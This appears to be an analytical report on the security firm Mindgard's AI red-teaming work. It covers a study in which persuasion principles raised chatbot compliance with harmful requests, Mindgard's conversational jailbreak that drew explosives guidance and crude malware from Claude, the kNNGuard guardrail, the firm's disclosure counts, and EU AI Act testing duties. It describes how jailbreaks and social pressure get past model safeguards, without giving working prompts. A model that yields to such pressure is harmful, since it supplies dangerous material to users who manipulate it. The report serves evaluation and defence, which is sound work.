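Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose for every model with every principle, and 19 of those 21 increases were statistically significant. This supports Mindgard's broad claim that social pressure works on chatbots, including ones that reason before they answer. It gives less support to the emphasis on flattery, since praise raised compliance only from 19% to 26%, one of the smallest effects, though a single compliment is a much weaker treatment than 25 turns of flattery. The researchers also warn against ranking the principles, because the wording of each prompt strongly affected the results.

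According to Knowledge at Wharton, changing who was supposedly asking raised Haiku's compliance with requests about one steroid from 6% to 66%. Reporting only that 60-point rise would be misleading, because the average rise in the study was 16 points. Meincke and colleagues also chose substances that the models neither always refused nor always helped with, so the 35.3% figure doesn't measure how often chatbots answer dangerous requests in general.

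Anthropic has proposed a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, for rating how much a jailbreak helps an attacker. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero regardless of the other factors. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

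The scale covers only cyberattacks, so the explosives and the school guidance fall outside it. Mindgard also obtained malicious code from Claude, but called the more dangerous sample "very crude", which suggests a low score. Publication raises the score, since a public technique gets the maximum for discoverability. Mindgard published much of its conversation with Claude, but withheld the exact wording of the simpler Snapchat bypass.

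Anthropic would be grading failures of its own product, and its scale would need changes before anyone used it to grade output about violence, because it reserves the top mark for output that would help experts. With explosives, amateurs are the bigger worry because they may gain a lot from instructions that an expert would find basic. Mindgard doesn't report having a specialist check whether Claude's instructions would work, so its post doesn't show how much they would help an amateur.

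### kNNGuard

Mindgard and Lancaster have also worked on defence. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) describes a guardrail that needs no training of its own. It uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text, because unsafe prompts may produce similar activations even when their wording differs.

To set up kNNGuard, an operator runs 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts through an ordinary language model and stores the activations from several of its layers. kNNGuard then runs each new prompt through the same model and finds the stored examples with the most similar activations, called its k nearest neighbours (kNN). It classifies the prompt by a vote among these neighbours, with closer ones counting for more. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) gives each neighbour's weight as one divided by its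 distance.

Suppose kNNGuard used only three neighbours instead of the standard 13. Two are unsafe, at distances of 0.2 and 0.4, and one is safe, at 0.4. Their weights are 5, 2.5 and 2.5, so the unsafe share of the vote is 7.5 out of 10, a risk score of 0.75. kNNGuard repeats this for each layer and averages the scores, giving more influence to layers that separate the safe and unsafe examples well.

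kNNGuard then calculates a second score in the same way from a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that a smaller program produces to represent what a text is about. If one score is clearly further from 0.5 than the other, kNNGuard uses that one, such as 0.75 over 0.55. Otherwise it blends them. It blocks the prompt if the final score is above a threshold the operator chooses.

Mindgard's *kNNGuard* (2026) reports tests of the kNNGuard filter in six areas: code instructions, code outputs, medical prompts, general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection. The general safety data included Aegis 2.0, a public collection of labelled prompts. kNNGuard's average F1 score, which combines the share of bad prompts a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 87.4%. Two filters from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 82.7% and 79.2%. kNNGuard took about 47 milliseconds per prompt,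 while the Nvidia filters took 126 and 455.

kNNGuard's 87.4% average overstates its performance as a security tool because it includes scores of 95% to 99% on the coding and medical areas, where the task was mostly to recognise off-topic requests. If that figure is a simple average, the three safety and security areas must have averaged about 77%. The Nvidia filter that scored 79.2% was tested only on safety, so kNNGuard may have no advantage there except speed. Mindgard cautions that the results are not fully comparable.

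The clearer benefit is that an operator can adapt the method quickly. Processing 13,854 examples took under seven minutes, compared with nearly seven hours to fine-tune the same model, and the recommended set of 100 took about eight seconds. A company that discovers a new attack could add examples of it the same day. But the method requires access to a model's activations, so most commercial chatbots can't be used directly.

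kNNGuard is weaker on long prompts. Ronchetti, who was not involved in the original work, tested it with two small open models and measured how often it ranked an unsafe prompt above a safe one, where 0.5 is guessing. On Aegis 2.0, the score from activations alone fell from 0.74 on short prompts to 0.55 on those over 1,000 tokens (word fragments). Activations change with length, so long prompts did not resemble the short stored examples. The combined score fell only from 0.78 to 0.72, because the embedding program read just the opening of each prompt, where the harmful subject was usually apparent. Harmful text deep in an innocent document would be a harder test.

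Adding a separate set of long examples raised the combined score on long prompts to 0.89, so part of the problem is easy to fix. A conversation like the one with Claude would also be difficult to filter because, by Mindgard's account, the tester never asked for the dangerous material. A filter that checked only the tester's messages might have found nothing to block, so it would have to check Claude's answers too.

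## Commercial interest, regulation and how far the claims can be checked

Mindgard's researchers find ways past guardrails, and the company sells protection against such attacks. Its software first finds the AI models, agents and connected tools that a customer has, including any that its security team doesn't know about. According to Mindgard, the software then studies those systems, attacks them automatically and sends the results to the customer's engineers and auditors. Mindgard's *See Beyond the Prompt* also describes runtime protection, which blocks attacks while a system is in use.

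Customers can hire Mindgard's researchers too. According to Mindgard's *AI Red Teaming Services*, a test of one application typically takes four to six weeks, including two or three weeks of attacks. Successful attacks then become tests in the software and run again whenever the customer changes the model or its instructions. This helps the customer and gives them a reason to keep the software after the project ends.

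TechIntelPro's *Mindgard Launches GuardBuster for AI Guardrail Testing* repeats Mindgard's description of its new testing tool as "independent validation" of guardrails. Mindgard is independent of the firms whose guardrails it tests, but it sells runtime protection to the same buyers, so it stands to gain when another firm's guardrail fails. Nobody has shown that this affects the results, but buyers still have reason to ask to see the full method.

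### Disclosures as proof of the product

Mindgard (2026) announced on 12 August that it had raised $30 million in a Series A, usually a start-up's first large round after seed funding. Album VC led the round, and Karma Ventures took part with four earlier investors: .406 Ventures, Atlantic Bridge, IQ Capital and Lakestar. The company plans to spend the money on product, engineering, sales and marketing.

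The announcement came 29 days after the Cursor disclosure. There is no evidence that Mindgard planned the timing, but the company presented the Cursor flaw, the Antigravity flaw and failures in ChatGPT's image guardrails as proof that its product works. It said customers' security teams benefit because each finding adds to the knowledge built into the software.

Mindgard is inconsistent about who finds the flaws. In the funding announcement it credits its platform with uncovering more than 150 of them, but on its services page it credits "the people running your engagement". Both may be partly true, but Mindgard doesn't say how many flaws were found by each. If Portnoy and his colleagues found most of them by hand, the disclosures are a better advertisement for hiring them than for buying the software.

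### From one flaw to a sales offer

*What is AI Red Teaming?* (2026), the main guide on Mindgard's blog, has the clearest example of how the company uses specific flaws to argue for a general need for red teaming. It states, "We found vulnerabilities in AI from OpenAI, Meta and AWS," then offers to find the weaknesses in readers' own AI. The guide repeatedly recommends Mindgard and concludes that "Automated AI red teaming is a must".

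The argument for repeated testing is good, because an AI product changes whenever its developers alter a prompt, a data source or a tool, and any of these changes can introduce a new vulnerability. If the garden furniture shop lets its chatbot issue refunds, last month's test didn't cover them. Mindgard writes that a one-off assessment is "valid only for the version tested", and it should have followed that advice before publishing the Cursor flaw. But a company can test repeatedly without buying Mindgard's software. In the guide, Mindgard lists free tools, including Nvidia's Garak and Microsoft's PyRIT, and fairly warns that they take more work to set up and maintain.

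The financial argument is much weaker. Citing an IBM report, Mindgard gives an average cost of $6 million for breaches involving AI, compared with $4.99 million for breaches generally, and says that one in four malicious breaches is "AI-enabled". That term normally means that the attacker used AI, perhaps to write convincing emails, and testing a company's own chatbot wouldn't stop those. More relevantly, over 20% of organisations reported breaches targeting their AI models or applications, but Mindgard gives no separate cost for these. It also claims that red teaming reduces the cost of a breach, citing a $2 million saving at organisations that use AI and automation in their security operations, but those organisations may not do any red teaming.

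Some of the sales material seems to be written partly for search engines. In *Automated AI Red Teaming for AI Systems and Agents*, Mindgard asks which red teaming platform is best and names itself, giving its disclosures as one reason. According to a note above the answers, they can support "machine-readable FAQ markup".

### What gets tested and published

The long posts cover coding tools and chatbots from famous companies, but much of the register concerns lower-profile software. Of its first 15 entries in November 2026, six were about Nvidia products and five about Anyscale's Ray Serve, which runs AI models across many computers. Three were about Joblib, which developers use to save and load models, and one was about Microsoft's ONNX Runtime.

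The register has totals for flaws reported, accepted and patched, but none for products that passed. The disclosures offer little good news beyond an occasional detail, such as the character change that made Microsoft's Prompt Shield more accurate. The main guide does cite evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute that defences are improving. The expert effort needed to jailbreak leading models rose 40-fold between two generations released six months apart in 2025, although testers still found universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of requests, in every system.

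Security researchers rarely announce that an attack failed, and a failed attack doesn't prove that a product is safe. But without knowing how many products Mindgard tested, readers can't tell whether its attacks succeed against nearly all of them or only a few.

There is still a good case for security companies doing this research. Users of Cursor and Junie got fixes without paying for the research, and few other organisations have a reason to pay for it. Universities do some of this work, but part of their funding comes from the AI industry. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft announced gifts to 18 university labs. Companies also look for faults in disclosures that criticise them, and even Cursor did not deny that the git.exe flaw existed.

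Commercial interest has more effect on which flaws readers hear about. Mindgard chooses what to test and what to promote, and its disclosure policy allows for "media engagement" on some findings. A flaw in Claude will interest more journalists than one in Joblib, and alarm about AI helps Mindgard's sales whether or not the latest flaw is typical. A CVE and a fix are strong evidence that a particular flaw was real, but even a hundred of them wouldn't show how risky the average AI product is, because Mindgard didn't choose its targets at random.

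### Counting the disclosures

In November 2026, Mindgard listed 156 reports to 24 vendors, covering 38 products. Vendors had accepted 132 (85%) as valid and fixed the flaws in 98 (63%), leaving 34 accepted flaws without a confirmed fix. The totals don't show how many of the other 24 reports had been rejected and how many were still awaiting an answer.

An 85% acceptance rate is impressive, because vendors often have reasons to reject reports. But Mindgard supplies the totals itself, and outsiders can't check them while so many entries remain unpublished. The number of reports also depends on how Mindgard divides up its findings. Two of the five Ray Serve entries use the same trick of inserting line-break characters into a web request to add extra lines, so a single correction might fix both.

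It is harder to say whether a flaw has been patched in AI behaviour than in ordinary software. Under its policy, Mindgard may accept a new filter or rewritten instructions as a fix, but may reject them if simple rewording gets past them. The rule is sensible, but some of the 98 fixes may therefore depend on Mindgard's judgement of what is good enough.

Mindgard's funding announcement claimed that the company had used its platform to "uncover and publicly disclose" more than 150 flaws. This overstated the number made public, unless Mindgard had published at least ten flaws that its register leaves out. The register's 156 entries include unpublished reports, and the first 15 still had the status "Upcoming" in November, three months after the announcement. At most 141 could therefore have been public. SiliconANGLE's *Mindgard raises $30M to handle security for AI models and applications* (2026)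 repeated the company's figure and attributed it to Mindgard.

Mindgard now claims "175+ public vulnerability disclosures" on its platform page, more than the register's total for published and unpublished reports combined. The November count can't support that claim, though the page may be newer. Mindgard also described all the 150-plus flaws as "high-impact", but the register gives no severity ratings and includes the Azure filter bypass, which Microsoft rated moderate.

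Mindgard supplied even less support for its claim that "the world's largest AI security lab" at Lancaster University underpins its work. The announcement gives no staff numbers or budget and doesn't compare the lab with any other, so readers can treat the claim as advertising. The UK's AI Security Institute and the large AI companies' own red teams do similar work, so Mindgard would at least need to define what it counts as a lab.

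### Advice on NIST and UK rules

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used framework for managing AI risks. Mindgard's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) correctly says that the NIST framework is voluntary, but near the end contradicts this by giving it as an example of regulators moving to mandate AI governance. The post's advice is sensible: list the AI systems in use, give each one an owner, work out what could go wrong, and keep measuring and reviewing. A small organisation can start with a checklist. Mindgard also recommends its own products at several steps and ends the main text with "Get a Mindgard demo now".

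Red teaming belongs mainly to Measure, one of the framework's four functions. Promptfoo's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* makes the same connection for a competing tool, so a link to NIST is no reason to prefer Mindgard. Mindgard also says in its main guide that NIST recommends red teaming across 12 categories of risk from generative AI. One is environmental impact, and attacking a chatbot seems unlikely to reveal much about that.

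The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Insentra's *AI Governance Will Stop Being Optional* describes how existing UK regulators apply general principles. Mindgard's description of its free compliance checklist mentions no UK rules. Pressure to test may come from security standards instead. Woolslayer's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* reports that the newest standards emphasise continuous checking and vulnerability disclosure, and describes a workshop with the UK's technology department on practical steps. Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which runs disclosure programmes and so has a commercial interest much like Mindgard's.

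### Who must test under the EU AI Act

Mindgard tells potential customers on its services page that red teaming is "a named obligation, not a nice-to-have". It cites Article 55 of the AI Act and correctly adds that the article covers providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires those providers to carry out and document adversarial testing. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

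Most of the businesses Mindgard addresses don't provide such models. According to CMS's *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*, the Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a scale that few developers reach. The furniture shop puts someone else's model into a chatbot, so the duty falls on the model's developer. Enkrypt AI, which also sells red teaming, says more directly than Mindgard that the duty doesn't apply to "enterprises that might use the models".

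CMS, a law firm, reads the Act more broadly, in a way that would help Mindgard. It suggests that a company launching its own chatbot on a model above the threshold would technically have to comply as well. This reading seems strained, because the Act distinguishes between a general-purpose model and the applications developers build with it, and Article 55 requires testing "of the model".

The main guide also wrongly states that most duties for high-risk AI systems began on 2 August 2026. That was the original plan, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Mindgard compiled the guide's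 comparison of tools in August 2026, so it had time to correct the date. A company relying on the guide could think it was already breaking the law and rush to buy testing.

The guide's warning about fines could mislead readers too. Just after describing Article 55, Mindgard mentions penalties of up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover "for the most serious violations". As Vanta explains, that maximum applies to AI practices the Act prohibits. Article 101 covers fines for providers of general-purpose models.

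Article 15 is more relevant to many of Mindgard's customers. The European Commission's summary, *Article 15*, says high-risk systems must resist attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors. These systems include some AI used in recruitment and credit assessment. The duty falls on the provider, normally whoever develops the system or sells it under their own name. Red teaming is an obvious way to check whether the defences work.

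Even then, a test report would cover only part of what the law requires. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identified legal problems and shortcomings in the security provisions of both articles. The promise in Mindgard's *Govern AI and Agents With Confidence* that "Mindgard makes sure you stay compliant" is therefore too strong.

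Testing can also create legal risks. Mindgard promotes its written findings as evidence for auditors, but CMS warns that people harmed by an AI product may ask for the same records in court. If a company knew from testing that its product could produce harmful output and released it anyway, the findings could help show that the product was defective. This risk is a good reason to fix the problems testers find, rather than to avoid testing. CMS advises companies to check before testing whether lawyer-client confidentiality would protect the results.

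The best legal argument for Mindgard's kind of work comes from a newer rule. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose and, according to the explanatory text of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks adequate safeguards. Unlike Article 55, the ban isn't limited to the largest models.

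The safeguards must "demonstrably prevent" such output or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. A provider would struggle to demonstrate that without attacking its own system or paying someone else to. If an outsider reports a way around the safeguards, the provider should take reasonable corrective measures. Snap closed a report as informative, which a company could no longer safely do when the report concerns this kind of content.
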